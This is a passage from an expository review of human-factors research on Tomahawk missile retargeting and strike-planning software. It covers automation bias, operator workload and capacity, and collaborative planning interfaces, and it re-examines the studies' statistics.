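A chi-square of 5.33 gives a p-value of about .02, close to the reported one. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small groups, gives about .04 for the same counts. A difference of eight students between the two halves could therefore produce a p-value like the one reported. That would be a drop of 25 percentage points in accuracy, but with samples this small the plausible range is about 5 to 45 points. A designer might accept the circles for the sake of speed if the drop were near 5 points, but they would be dangerous if it were near 45.

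If the choice of test were the only fault, the right test might well give a similar answer. But Cummings and Guerlain may also have paired the wrong data, which would be worse. They say they chose McNemar's test because "the independent and dependent variables are dichotomous," meaning that each has two values. The independent variable is whether the recommendation was right, and the dependent variable is whether the student was right. Their wording suggests that they may have treated these two facts about each student as the pair.

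If so, the test compared the number of students who were wrong despite good advice with the number who were right despite bad advice. For example, if 24 of 32 students were right with good advice and 21 of 32 with bad advice, then 8 were wrong despite good advice and 21 were right despite bad advice. McNemar's test on 8 and 21 gives p = .024, exactly the value in the manuscript. But the two groups would hardly differ in accuracy. An ordinary chi-square test comparing 24 of 32 with 21 of 32 gives a statistic of 0.67 and a p-value of about .41, which is no evidence of a difference.

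These counts are also invented, and others would produce .024 too, so the match doesn't establish what happened. But it means the reported p-value is compatible with bad advice having almost no effect. Used this way, the test is significant whenever enough students are right overall, whether or not they follow the computer. Anyone with the four numbers behind the chart could check this in a few minutes.

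This experiment could have made good use of McNemar's test. The students who got bad advice had also made a decision without circles. If that decision had involved an equally awkward report, the researchers could have paired each student's two answers and tested whether more students went wrong with the circles than without them. This would also have dealt with the harder-problem objection.

### Conflicting accounts of the design

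The published descriptions differ on whether each student worked both with and without the circles. In the manuscript, every student works once with them and once without, and the researchers analyse the times as repeated measures, meaning several measurements from the same people. Cummings's 2004 conference paper instead describes two separate groups. The manuscript also refers to half of "the subjects with the decision aid," as if some students never had it.

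If there were two groups of 32, only 16 students got bad advice and 16 got good advice. McNemar's test would be the wrong test for both accuracy results, since neither would compare paired data. The drop in accuracy would also be based on half as many students.

The manuscript's version is more likely to be right. It gives the length of the break between the two sessions and the precautions about their order, which would make no sense if each student had attended only one. The chart also supports this version. With 16 students in each half, no bar could be higher than 16, so there would be little reason to draw a scale up to 30. The F statistic doesn't show which version is right, because the 62 in F(1,62) is the number of students minus the number of groups. It would be 62 whether the 64 students each used both displays and were grouped by the quality of their advice, or were split into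 one group with circles and one without.

In their later summary, Cummings and colleagues change another detail. They report evidence of automation bias with an aid that "recommended a single course of action," but the students' sheets also showed the other candidates and their deadlines. Someone who read only the summary would think the computer hid these alternatives. Hiding them would probably make people more likely to follow bad advice, but this experiment didn't test that.

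### Leaving the rankings out of the simulator

Cummings and Guerlain were more careful about cause and effect than the later summary. They wrote that the McNemar results did not establish causation but suggested that the aid "induces a bias and should be redesigned or not used." They also called the results preliminary and ambiguous, and noted similar findings in aviation. In their abstract they go a little further, claiming that the experiment "demonstrated" that more automation doesn't necessarily improve a controller's performance. This is fair for accuracy, if only because "not necessarily" is a weak claim, but the circles did improve speed.

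The researchers chose not to use the aid. The next prototype, a computer simulation of the job, would find the candidate missiles automatically and show them in the matrix with their deadlines, but it would not rank them. The researchers planned to reconsider the rankings after watching how people chose missiles in the simulator. They thought a new system should be conservative until then, especially one that controls weapons.

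The decision to leave the circles out of a prototype is easier to defend than the evidence for it. Omitting them takes little effort and is easy to reverse, and researchers who want to learn how people choose a missile shouldn't begin by telling them which one to pick. An operator with a six-minute deadline would lose very little without the circles if they saved only 20 seconds, but might lose a candidate if they saved three minutes. The missing decision times therefore matter almost as much as the missing counts.

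The researchers had also mentioned redesign, but the experiment did not show what to change. It tested one kind of ranking, which gave no reasons and did not let students add a fact and see the order change. In the invented example, the operator could avoid the mistake if the display let them mark the command post as destroyed and run the formula again. They would still have to realise that the report matters, but would no longer have to redo the ranking mentally. The results do not show whether such a display would help.

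The simulator that followed had two displays. According to Cummings, the right display had a map of every missile and target, with a time bar for launch, impact and remaining fuel. The left display was for retargeting decisions and messages. The simulator was much closer to the real job than a printed sheet, because the missiles moved and the deadlines approached.

The matrix itself did better in testing than the circles. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested it with 42 University of Virginia students, who used a computer interface either with or without the matrix. Jones and Guerlain concluded that the matrix was useful. The students supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and the experiment did not confirm what earlier simulations had found about the effect of that number.

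## Testing the operator under load: the missile control simulations

The researchers left out the circles and then tested their simulator with 42 people from the Navy. The display did not rank the candidate missiles, so the results concern workload and attention, not whether a naval operator would accept bad advice. *From Legacy C2 Systems Toward Mission-Centered Design* (Kellmeyer and Osga, 2004) describes the Navy's tests of new Tomahawk control software from the same period. It doesn't report that anyone was given a wrong recommendation either.

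These experiments still bear on automation bias, because an operator needs time and attention to notice that a recommendation is wrong.

### Measuring workload through a chat box

*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes the chat box on the simulator's left screen, beside the matrix. It received three kinds of message. Information messages carried non-critical news, health and status messages from the missiles gave their position and condition, and action messages required the operator to do something or answer a superior. Operators could filter the messages by kind.

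During each session, the researchers also used the chat box to send questions as action messages, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by 07:30, or which missile the operator would choose if a particular target needed one as soon as possible. They measured workload by how long the operator took to answer, since a busy person has less attention to spare, and situation awareness by whether the answer was correct.

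Psychologists call this kind of extra work a secondary task. In traditional versions, people tap or estimate the passing of time, which would be out of place at a missile console. Navy ships already used chat, so Cummings expected the chat questions to measure workload without changing the job.

Operators received some questions while they were only watching missiles and others while they had to retarget one. Their response times indicated a higher workload during retargeting. Workload also rose with the complexity of the scenario and the number of missiles, and overall performance got worse. Cummings does not give the response times in this paper, or a number of missiles at which performance broke down.

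### Answering messages before retargeting missiles

The researchers repeatedly told participants that retargeting came first and that they should answer questions only when nothing else was happening. Many participants still answered every question before turning to an urgent retargeting task.

In an unplanned analysis that she calls exploratory, Cummings classed participants as "chatty" if they were still responding to a message ten seconds after the simulator announced a retargeting. Chatty participants had lower performance scores (r = −0.292, p = .008), which were based on the speed and accuracy of their decisions. The label still predicted a lower score in a regression that included the experiment's main variables (beta = −0.218, p = .015).

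The relationship is modest: the squared correlation is 0.085, so the label accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. The regression figure is in standard deviations, and the gap in scores it implies depends on how many participants were chatty, which Cummings doesn't report. If half were, the chatty participants would be a little under half a standard deviation below the others.

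Some of the relationship may come from how the score was built. If the simulator timed decisions from the alert, an operator who kept typing for ten seconds after it would automatically score lower. That delay matters when a missile is about to pass its last turning point, but it doesn't show that operators who chatted more chose worse missiles. Cummings does not report speed and accuracy separately for them.

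It is also uncertain whether the chatting led to the poor decisions or followed from them. An operator who could not work out which missile to send might have turned to a chat question that was easier to answer.

The simulator's design also encouraged people to answer. The questions came from a supervisor as action messages, the same category that carried orders. Cummings calls this the most important kind of message, yet the training ranked answering the questions as the least important task. Operators had to read a message to tell whether it was an order or a question, so the questions interrupted them even if they didn't answer. People used to military discipline may also find it hard to leave a superior's question unanswered, even when an experimenter has told them it's a low priority.

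The problem also arose outside the laboratory. Navy ships used chat as a primary means of communicating with each other during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Cummings cites a military spokesman who said managing it was sometimes a "nightmare."

### Forty-two people and about eighty observations

The reported p-value does not fit 42 independent observations. A correlation of −0.292 among 42 people gives a t statistic of

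0.292 × √40 / √(1 − 0.292²) = 1.93

and a two-sided p-value of about .06, which misses the usual threshold of .05. To get .008 from the same correlation takes about 81 or 82 observations.

That is close to twice 42, so each person most likely contributed two test sessions, with two or three sessions missing. Cummings never states the unit of analysis for the correlation, but she refers to awareness scores "for each test session." She analysed those scores with a linear mixed model, which, unlike an ordinary correlation, can account for several measurements from the same person.

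Two sessions from one person are not two independent pieces of evidence, because a quick and careful operator is likely to do well in both. Cummings also seems to have labeled people, not sessions, as chatty, so the same label may have counted twice. The p-value of .008 would be about right if each person's two scores were unrelated, but it would return to about .06 if the second score only repeated the first, so the true strength of the evidence is probably somewhere in between.

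The finding is therefore weaker than it looks, though the correlation is not the only support for it. The researchers also saw many participants do what they had been told not to do, and that observation does not depend on a p-value. It remains uncertain how much this hurt the participants' performance.

### No measured loss of situation awareness

The participants' awareness scores did not differ significantly between levels of workload. Cummings suggests that the questions and their timing may have been too insensitive to detect a change, or that the chat box, which was supposed to measure awareness, may have interfered with it by causing some participants to lose track of the missiles. In her abstract, she states more firmly that the fixation on chat led to a loss of situation awareness, but the paper's results support this only as a possibility.

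A simpler explanation is that the participants could look up many of the answers. One question was how many targets were short of missiles, which the printed version of the matrix had shown in its bottom rows. Someone who had lost track of the strike could still search the screen for the number and type it in. The answer would be slow but correct, which would raise the workload measure and leave the awareness measure unchanged, much as the experiment found. A common alternative is to freeze the simulation and blank the screens before asking, so that people have to answer from memory.

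Participants who put the chat questions ahead of the missiles also complicate the workload measure, which works only if people answer questions with whatever attention they have left over. Someone who neglects the missiles to answer a question will answer quickly and appear to have attention to spare, even when a retargeting is waiting. The measure probably understated the workload of the people who managed it worst.

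### How many missiles one operator can handle

Cummings left the full analysis of awareness to another paper from the project, *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007). That paper is mainly about capacity, the number of vehicles one person can supervise. The Navy cared about this because a strike could include far more missiles than anyone could follow individually.

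Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, explain one way to calculate an upper limit. (UAVs are unmanned aerial vehicles, or drones.) The method starts with the time a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops too far, and the time an operator needs to put it right. Suppose a missile can fly for 18 minutes unattended and then needs 2 minutes of work. While it flies, the operator can attend to nine others, so the limit is

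18 / 2 + 1 = 10 missiles.

This assumes that the operator turns to each missile the moment it needs help. In practice a missile may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the working time. If the average wait is 4 minutes, the limit falls to

18 / (2 + 4) + 1 = 4 missiles.

In a simulation where one person supervised four drones attacking air defences, accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67 percent. Most of the waiting came from operators losing situation awareness. Even when a highly automated system left the operator only exceptions to handle, the prediction fell by 36 percent. Participants who chatted a lot in the Tomahawk simulator caused similar waits, since the missile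 that needed redirecting flew on while they typed.

The formula suits drones better than Tomahawks because it treats the vehicles as identical and independent. One Tomahawk diversion can set off others, so a single event can create several tasks, and the true limit would be lower than the formula gives.

A cruder measure is the share of time an operator is busy. According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies have found that performance drops significantly when this share exceeds 70 percent. Suppose a retargeting comes up every ten minutes and takes six minutes to handle, so the operator is busy 60 percent of the time. Four chat questions in the same ten minutes, at 30 seconds each, would raise the share to 80 percent, which is over the threshold, even with the same number of missiles in the air.

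This is one reason capacity estimates vary so much. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled from 1 to 12 aircraft. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, a study with experienced operators, one person could monitor the condition of up to 15 unmanned aircraft but could not manage the missions of more than three. Better displays and decision aids improved performance but did little to raise that number. A Tomahawk operator alternates between the two kinds of work, watching for long periods and then managing several missiles at once, so a limit based on the quiet periods would be far too high for the busy ones.

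The student experiment by Jones and Guerlain, which found the matrix useful, was also an attempt to confirm the earlier Tomahawk estimates of how load affected performance. Its comparison of 8, 12 and 16 missiles did not confirm them. (Its 42 students were a different group from the 42 Navy participants.)

This failure to find a difference doesn't show that load is harmless. If each student worked with only one number of missiles, there were 14 students at each load, and a comparison between two such groups would miss a true difference of three-quarters of a standard deviation about half the time. A design in which every student worked at all three loads would have been more sensitive, so finding no difference would be stronger evidence against an effect. The number of missiles is also only a rough measure of load, since sixteen missiles that all stay on course demand less of the operator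 than eight missiles and three emergent targets.

Crew planners shouldn't take a fixed workload limit from this work. Operators very likely do worse at some point as they get busier, as the Navy simulations suggested, but that point depends on the display, their other duties and the number of surprises.

### One operator doing the work of four

The Navy also wanted smaller crews, and it tried to get them by reorganising the software. Kellmeyer and Osga, who worked at a Navy laboratory in San Diego, thought the existing Tomahawk screens wasted the operator's effort. The programmers had divided each job into functions and put them behind menus. Operators had to remember which windows a task required and in what order, and some relied on sticky notes.

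Their replacement, the Task Manager, listed every strike in progress with a coloured cell for each step, such as planning or execution. The colour showed how complete the step was and whether it had a problem, and clicking the cell opened the screens for that step. In their slides, they compare the old approach to setting the timer on a video recorder and the new one to choosing "Record football game."

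Twenty-one trained Tomahawk operators, 19 from the US Navy and two from the Royal Navy, tried both versions. Their secondary task was to read a digital time from a card and say whether the hands of a clock would form an acute or an obtuse angle at that time. They completed about 60 more of these puzzles with the Task Manager than with the older design, almost twice as many. The puzzle was less realistic than the questions in the Virginia simulator, but operators were unlikely to mistake it for an order from a superior.

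The operators also got through the screens faster. Kellmeyer and Osga report that the time fell from about 15 minutes to 11, although the chart in their slides stops at 650 seconds, too low to show 15 minutes. They warn that the sample was too small for firm statistical conclusions. The new screens also freed some of the operators' attention for monitoring missiles after launch, but the test did not include that task.

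In a more ambitious test, ten operators each worked alone through a 90-minute scenario that would normally occupy a team of four for several hours. Using the Task Manager and additional decision aids, they together made 309 of 312 launches on time, or 99 percent, and rated their workload as low to average. They did better on questions that required understanding or anticipating events than on those that required finding a particular piece of information.

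This is an impressive result, but the test didn't include a team of four or a single operator with the old software working through the same 90 minutes, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from the new screens. The 312 launches also came from only ten people. Perhaps most importantly, a launch can be on time and still use the wrong missile, so an operator who approved every draft without reading it might have scored very well on timing.

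Kellmeyer and Osga write that an operator busy with other tasks may use a draft solution as is if it is "80% effective," while an operator with more time can edit and improve it. Using the draft unedited is reasonable if it is known to be adequate, but much less so if the missing 20 percent includes a fact that makes the whole draft wrong, which a busy operator may not discover.

The Navy continued to simplify the software. In C4ISRNET's *Tomahawks get faster processors better flight paths* (2017), a Navy programme manager said upgrades had "significantly simplified" the interface and recalled that operators used to have many windows open.

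### How load could reduce checking

Naval operators under load let urgent decisions wait, and students given a ranked recommendation decided faster. The idea that busy operators check a computer's advice less carefully is an inference from these two separate findings, since none of the experiments measured it.

Suppose the operator in the earlier surface-to-air missile launcher example needs one minute to accept the marked missile, or four minutes to compare the candidates and recall the briefing about a second launcher. With one emergent target and a six-minute deadline, the operator can do the full comparison. If two such targets appear together, two full comparisons take eight minutes, so the second finishes too late. The operator has to accept at least one recommendation with little or no review. Answering questions in the chat box would use up the remaining time.

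Interruptions could do harm even when the operator has enough time. Cummings cites a 1987 Northwest Airlines crash in which air traffic control had interrupted the crew during a checklist. The crew never finished it, tried to take off with the wrong flap setting and crashed, killing 154 people. Similarly, a retargeting operator who stops comparing candidates to answer a message may return, see the marked missile and forget that one candidate is still unexamined.

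A recommendation that saves the operator three minutes of routine comparison could also leave more time to think about the intelligence report. A light workload has risks too, since people can lose situation awareness when they are bored. So it isn't safe to assume that operators always check less as their workload increases.

An experiment could settle this by giving naval operators the same wrong recommendation and the same contrary report under light and heavy workloads, and by running matching trials without a recommendation. If heavy workload made operators choose badly both with and without a recommendation, the workload itself would explain the errors. If it did so mainly when the computer had recommended a missile, workload would be making automation bias worse.

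Cummings proposed reducing the load with software that holds back messages until a quiet moment. She recognised that this could deprive operators of information they later needed. Her example is a conversation about minor weapon faults on another ship, which seems irrelevant until the operator's own ship fails and has to hand over control of its missiles. Similarly, if the report about a second launcher arrived by chat during a retargeting and the software classified it as unrelated to the first launcher, the operator would send the loitering missile without seeing the reason to keep it.

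## Planning a strike before launch with a computer-generated plan

Retargeting means choosing one missile from a few candidates. Before launch, a planner has to assign missiles from a full stock to a list of missions, and a missile given to one mission is no longer available for the others. A computer can draw up a complete plan in seconds, but the planner then has to judge dozens of connected assignments instead of one recommended missile.

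### Matching missiles to missions

Brown and colleagues wrote in 2005 that the Navy's strike coordinators still assigned missiles by hand, without a decision aid or manual. They gave the example of a plan that needs 100 missiles from a stock of 250 on seven ships. Each missile cost about $600,000.

Researchers at MIT built planning software called StrikeView for a simplified version of this job. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, describes two hard constraints, which every assignment must meet. The missile must have the guidance equipment that the mission needs, which may be satellite navigation (GPS), DSMAC (a system that compares the ground below with stored images), or both. It must also carry the right warhead (penetrating, unitary or submunition).

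StrikeView also has three soft constraints, or preferences that make one permissible plan better than another. A plan should cover high-priority missions before low-priority ones, use missiles with a high "firing rate" (here, the probability of hitting the target), and take missiles from ships that are due back in port soon. Brown and colleagues explain the last preference by saying that ships staying in the area will need their missiles for later strikes.

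Soft constraints can conflict. For example, the most accurate missile may be on a ship that is staying for another month, so the planner has to decide how much accuracy to give up to keep that missile in reserve.

### A valid plan that is not the best

Here is an invented strike with four missions and four missiles.

| Mission | Priority | Guidance needed | Warhead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | High | GPS | Unitary |
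| Power station | High | DSMAC | Unitary |
| Bunker | Medium | GPS | Penetrating |
| Warehouse | Low | GPS | Unitary |

| Missile | Guidance | Warhead | Firing rate | Days to port |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPS and DSMAC | Unitary | 90% | 10 |
| 2 | GPS | Unitary | 80% | 10 |
| 3 | GPS | Penetrating | 85% | 20 |
| 4 | GPS | Penetrating | 80% | 2 |

Suppose the computer goes down the list of missions and gives each one the most accurate suitable missile that is still free. The bridge gets missile 1. The power station gets nothing, because no other missile has DSMAC. The bunker gets missile 3 and the warehouse gets missile 2.

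This plan breaks no hard constraint, but a better one sends missile 2 to the bridge and missile 1 to the power station, leaving the warehouse without a missile. If a high-priority mission is worth 60 points, a medium one 30 and a low one 10, and each counts in proportion to the chance of a hit, the computer's plan scores

60 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.85 + 10 × 0.80 = 87.5

and the better plan scores

60 × 0.80 + 60 × 0.90 + 30 × 0.85 = 127.5.

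(Boussemart and colleagues used the same three weights in a formula that also counted days to port.) If the power station had been first in the list, the computer's rule would have found the better plan.

A planner would find a hard-constraint violation more easily. If the computer had sent missile 2 to the power station, one line of the plan would pair a GPS-only missile with a mission that needs DSMAC, and software could highlight that line in red. In the valid but inferior plan, every line is correct, and the line for the bridge looks especially good because it has the most accurate missile. To improve the plan, the planner has to give the bridge a less accurate missile.

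The uncovered power station is only a weak clue, because three missions need a unitary warhead and only two missiles carry one, so every plan leaves at least one of those missions uncovered. The planner has to work out whether a different plan could have covered the power station, and what the trade-off would have been.

Finding improvements to a plan gets much harder as the strike grows. With 100 assignments, a planner can look for violations by checking 100 lines. Checking whether any two missiles should swap assignments means considering 4,950 pairs, and some improvements require reassigning three or more missiles.

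The choice between missiles 3 and 4 for the bunker is a matter of preference. Missile 3 is slightly more accurate, but missile 4 is on a ship that leaves in two days. A competent planner could replace 3 with 4 or leave the plan alone.

Brown and colleagues describe an example of the same kind of fault. A ship stores eight missiles of types A, B and C in two rows. The first row holds B, A, C, B and the second holds C, B, A, A. For engineering reasons, the ship can fire only one missile from each row in a salvo. The current mission needs one A and one B.

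If the planner takes the A from the first row and the B from the second, the mission succeeds, but the first row has no A left and the second has no B, so the next salvo can't include two As or two Bs. Taking a B from the first row and an A from the second leaves all three types in both rows, so the ship can fire any pair. The simple rule "use the first A you find, then the first B" produces the worse plan. Brown and colleagues suspect that an early Navy attempt to automate these assignments had this flaw.

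### What a planning program should aim for

Brown and colleagues describe work at the Naval Postgraduate School that defined the best plan by a list of goals in strict order. A lower goal matters only when plans tie on every goal above it. The first goal is to cover as many targets as possible. The next are to leave ships on their other duties, use missiles from departing ships, and keep the remaining missiles evenly spread among the ships that stay. A goal near the bottom is to avoid using "over-qualified" missiles, the mistake in the invented example, where the bridge got a missile with DSMAC that it didn't need.

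Brown and colleagues say that knowledgeable authorities reviewed this list and found it acceptable, but it was not official doctrine. A coordinator who disagreed with the list's order could reasonably reject a plan that was optimal by the program's standard.

Exact optimisation was slow, so the school's students also wrote heuristics, which find a good answer quickly but don't guarantee the best one. One planned a strike on 104 targets from seven ships and submarines in under ten seconds. Its developer also made sure that no simple adjustment could improve the result. Brown and colleagues thought this was key to keeping planners' confidence, because a planner who found a small flaw might lose faith in the whole program.

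Planners who never find flaws in the computer's plans may also stop checking for them. Brown and colleagues still wanted an expert involved to deal with circumstances the program's designers could not anticipate. A later version let the coordinator take over all or part of the planning while the software showed how each change affected the efficiency of the whole strike.

### An overview for the strike coordinator

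A coordinator who assigns missions by hand also has to keep track of the whole plan, and software did not necessarily help. O'Hargan and Guerlain complained in *Design of a Resource Allocation Planning System* that most resource allocation programs worked more like organisational charts than decision aids.

*Measuring the effectiveness of an overview display* (2004) describes a prototype for the Tomahawk strike coordinator that showed each ship's characteristics graphically and included a tool for assigning missions to ships. The researchers trained each of 32 undergraduates on one of two versions, with or without a high-level overview. Students with the overview made assignments faster and rated their own situation awareness higher.

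The overview may have spared the students from switching between ships and remembering what each one carried. But a high rating shows only that the students felt well informed, and they could have felt that way while missing a fault like the one in the bridge plan. Faster assignments are not necessarily better, either. The students also made the assignments themselves, so the experiment can't show whether an overview helps people find faults in a computer-generated plan.

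### Three ways of sharing the work

A planner and a computer can also build the plan together. In *Collaborative Human–Automation Decision Making*, Cummings and Bruni (2009) argue that the ten-level scale of automation has no level for this. The scale mainly describes who has the authority to act and barely covers who builds the solution.

They divide the work into three roles. A moderator keeps the process moving, a generator produces possible plans, and a decider makes the final choice. They score each role from 2, when the person does it alone, to −2, when the computer does it alone, with 0 meaning the two share it equally.

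Cummings and Bruni applied this scheme to three interfaces for matching Tomahawks to missions. Only the generator's score differed among them. The moderator and decider both scored 2 in all three, because the person controlled the process and made the final choice.

| Interface | What the planner worked with | Generator score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tables of missiles and missions, with sorting, summaries and warnings of mismatches | 1 |
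| 2 | The same tables, plus an automatic search that the planner steered by choosing and ranking its criteria | 0 |
| 3 | Graphical displays and an automatic search with fewer criteria to choose from | −1 |

The search was called Automatch. With interface 2, a planner could use it to generate a plan, then keep the result, change it by hand, or change the criteria and search again. Interface 3 also had tools for examining how a plan would change under different conditions, but it did not show the raw data.

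Twenty US Navy personnel who would use such a tool in their work tested the interfaces. They performed worse with interface 3 than with interface 1 (p = .011) or interface 2 (p = .031). The difference between interfaces 1 and 2 was not significant (p = .119). Cummings and Bruni report only these p-values and a ranking in the chapter, not the scores, so readers cannot tell how much worse the participants did with interface 3.

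Cummings and Bruni attribute the poor result with interface 3 to the generator role, since the other two roles stayed the same. But the interface also replaced tables with graphics and hid the raw data. A planner who performed badly with it may have disliked the graphics, or may have needed a number that was no longer on the screen. They acknowledge that trust and visual design probably affected the results too. Testing an interface with the original tables and the more restricted search would have isolated the effect of the automation.

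The evidence against interface 3 is also weaker than two significant results suggest. If the p-values aren't already corrected for the three comparisons, a strict correction would lower the threshold from .05 to about .017, and only the difference between interfaces 1 and 3 would remain significant. With 20 people, the test could have missed a useful difference between interfaces 1 and 2.

Cummings and Bruni (2010), in *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, were more cautious after comparing three schemes, most likely the same interfaces. Across several measures, none was clearly the best. They wrote that the choice should depend on advantages and drawbacks, including workload, how well the tool matches its intended design, and mission performance.

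The two conclusions are compatible. An interface that produces slightly worse plans could still be worth using if it greatly reduced the planner's workload, especially when the alternative is no finished plan. The acceptable loss of plan quality depends on the deadline.

### Reversing the priorities with ninety seconds left

Boussemart and colleagues tested how people respond to a much tighter deadline. They recruited 18 people, mostly MIT students, and analysed 16 because software faults spoiled the data for the other two. After a slide presentation and as much practice as they wanted, the participants planned two strikes in StrikeView. They could match missiles to missions by hand, use the automatic search, or combine the two. Each strike had more missions than missiles.

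Both strikes had a five-minute deadline, which pilot tests had shown to be comfortable. In one strike, a message after three and a half minutes made low-priority missions high-priority and vice versa, leaving participants a minute and a half to revise the plan. Nine people began with the unchanged strike and seven with the one that changed.

In the invented strike, the same message would make the warehouse worth 60 points and the bridge and power station worth 10 each. The plan that had scored 127.5 would fall to 42.5, while the computer's original plan would score 82.5. The best plan would now send missile 1 to the warehouse and missile 2 to the bridge, for 87.5. So a planner who had found the best plan before the message would have more to fix than one who had accepted the computer's original plan.

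Participants used the automation more in the strike that changed. Boussemart and colleagues sorted sessions by how often the participant used it (never, once, or at least twice). The odds of being in a higher category were twice as high for that strike (95% interval 1.16 to 3.42, p = .01).

Doubled odds mean that a larger share of participants used the automation at least once, not that they called it twice as often. If half the participants used it in the undisturbed strike, the odds were one to one, and doubling them gives two to one, or 67 percent of participants. The ends of the interval correspond to 54 and 77 percent, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to large. The method Boussemart and colleagues used also tends to understate uncertainty with so few participants, so the true range is probably wider.

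The researchers attribute the increase to time pressure. Automation use didn't differ between the two strikes during the first three and a half minutes, so it's unlikely that one strike was simply harder. But the message both left participants with little time and made their existing plan out of date. Someone who had used the automation for the first plan would have a reason to run it again even with an hour left. A third strike, with the same reversal and plenty of time to respond, would have separated the two causes.

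Overall performance did not differ significantly between the strikes. Boussemart and colleagues suggest that the pressure may have been too mild to hurt performance, or that greater use of the automation may have offset its effect. The test could also have missed a real difference, since with 16 people it had only about an even chance of detecting a moderate one.

The researchers found no significant change in strategy either. They used a version of TRACS, which *Visualizing operators' cognitive strategies in multivariate optimization* describes as a tool for reconstructing the steps of a person's thinking from their use of a planning interface. With it, they analyzed mouse actions in groups of three. Three sequences accounted for about 85 percent of all interactions. In two of them, participants browsed the data and chose items by hand. In the third, they selected a criterion, ran the automatic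 search and evaluated the result.

People called the automation more often but did not use the third sequence significantly more. One possible explanation is that most participants called it only once or twice, so a few extra calls made little difference among all their mouse actions. The record can show that somebody opened the details of a proposed match, but it may not show whether they read the details carefully or only glanced at them.

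### Greater use without evidence of bias

Participants learned in training that StrikeView's automation never broke a hard constraint, but that its plans would probably not be the best. With ninety seconds left and an obsolete plan on the screen, asking for a valid replacement was sensible.

Greater use is not evidence of automation bias, because the study included no wrong recommendation comparable to the one in the 64-student experiment. It also counted requests for a plan, and participants could still change or discard the plans they requested.

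Bias could have appeared in a different version of the task, in which a planner reran the search after the reversal but forgot to change a setting that still favoured the old high-priority missions. The resulting plan would have satisfied every hard constraint but been wrong for the new orders. A planner who had read the message and accepted that plan anyway would have made an error of commission.

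Pressure also stopped some participants from using the automation when the priorities changed. Several said they had been unable to think clearly and realized only afterwards that they should have used it. Boussemart and colleagues think more training might have helped, because participants seemed to improve between their first strike and their second.

### Refusing the aid and adjusting its plan

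Some participants refused to use the automation. They disliked relying on an unfamiliar algorithm that the training had described as suboptimal, and they usually felt they could do better by hand. Most of them also said it wasn't worth the effort to learn how the feature worked. The researchers had the impression that these people had the most trouble when the priorities changed, but they did not test this statistically.

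The prize may have encouraged participants to look for a better plan than the computer's. Everyone received $10, and the best performer would also receive a $60 gift certificate. Anyone could get the computer's plan by pressing a button, so it seemed unlikely to win. Naval planners don't compete in this way, and their commander may want only an adequate plan delivered on time.

Experienced operators can have other reasons to reject a computer's plan. *Human-Automation Collaboration in Dynamic Mission Planning* (Linegang, Stoner and colleagues) reports that evaluations of Navy-funded planning software for unmanned vehicles found critical conflicts between what operators expected and what the software produced. An operator who sees such a conflict may have spotted a mistake, or may have failed to see why an unusual plan is better. Brown and colleagues wanted their Tomahawk display to show why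 the software had chosen each missile, which would help an operator tell these cases apart.

One StrikeView participant, an experienced US Air Force officer who was used to designing flight plans with a computer, considered the automated plan "good enough." Boussemart and colleagues observed that users like him still tried to improve the plan but made only limited changes, because they weren't very familiar with the data. The decision ladder would predict this drawback. But these users could produce an acceptable new plan almost at once when the orders changed.

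A participant who said he trusted the algorithm got the best score in the strike that changed. After the priorities reversed, he ran the automation and then changed the assignments of two missiles. This used the time well, because the computer rebuilt the whole plan instantly and left him most of the ninety seconds to look for an improvement. Boussemart and colleagues don't explain how he found the two missiles worth changing. He was also only one of 16 participants, and the researchers don't compare the average scores of people who trusted the automation and people who refused it.

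## Checking the finding against comparable experiments

The student experiment suggested that a wrong recommendation leads people to choose worse missiles, but Cummings and Guerlain did not report how students without the circles handled equally awkward intelligence. Aviation researchers had already run better-controlled tests. They gave some people a computer aid and others none, put everyone through the same kinds of events, and deliberately made the aid fail.

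### The same events with and without an aid

In the monitoring study from *Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, 80 students each worked at a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving circle while watching gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker, they had to press the correct button. This happened 100 times in a little over an hour.

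Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and showed which button to press. It was correct for 88 events, missed six, and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail but the gauges and map never would, so the students could always find the answer by glancing at the right instrument.

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same three percentages from the published version of the study. (The NASA report's discussion says that students with the aid got 65 percent of the unannounced events right. Its own averages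 give 59 percent, so someone probably copied the figure from the wrong-instruction result.)

Only the missed events provide a controlled comparison, because a student without an aid can't follow its wrong instructions. The lack of a control for wrong instructions matters less here than in the Tomahawk experiment, because few people would press a button for a gauge in its normal range unless something prompted them to. But someone retargeting without the circles still has to choose a missile, and may choose the one the computer would have marked.

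An experiment on aircraft icing did have a control for wrong advice. Sarter and Schroeder, in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested 27 pilots in a simulator with a system for detecting ice. Ice on the wing and ice on the tailplane can both cause a stall, but pilots recover from the two in roughly opposite ways, so mistaking one for the other is dangerous. Nine pilots had a status display showing where the ice was, nine had a command display showing what to do about it, and nine had neither.

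Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), a group that includes Sarter, add that the researchers assigned the pilots to displays at random. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, 16 of them with ice, and the aid was right 70 percent of the time. Pilots stalled 30 percent of the time without an aid, 18 percent with accurate information and 89 percent with inaccurate information.

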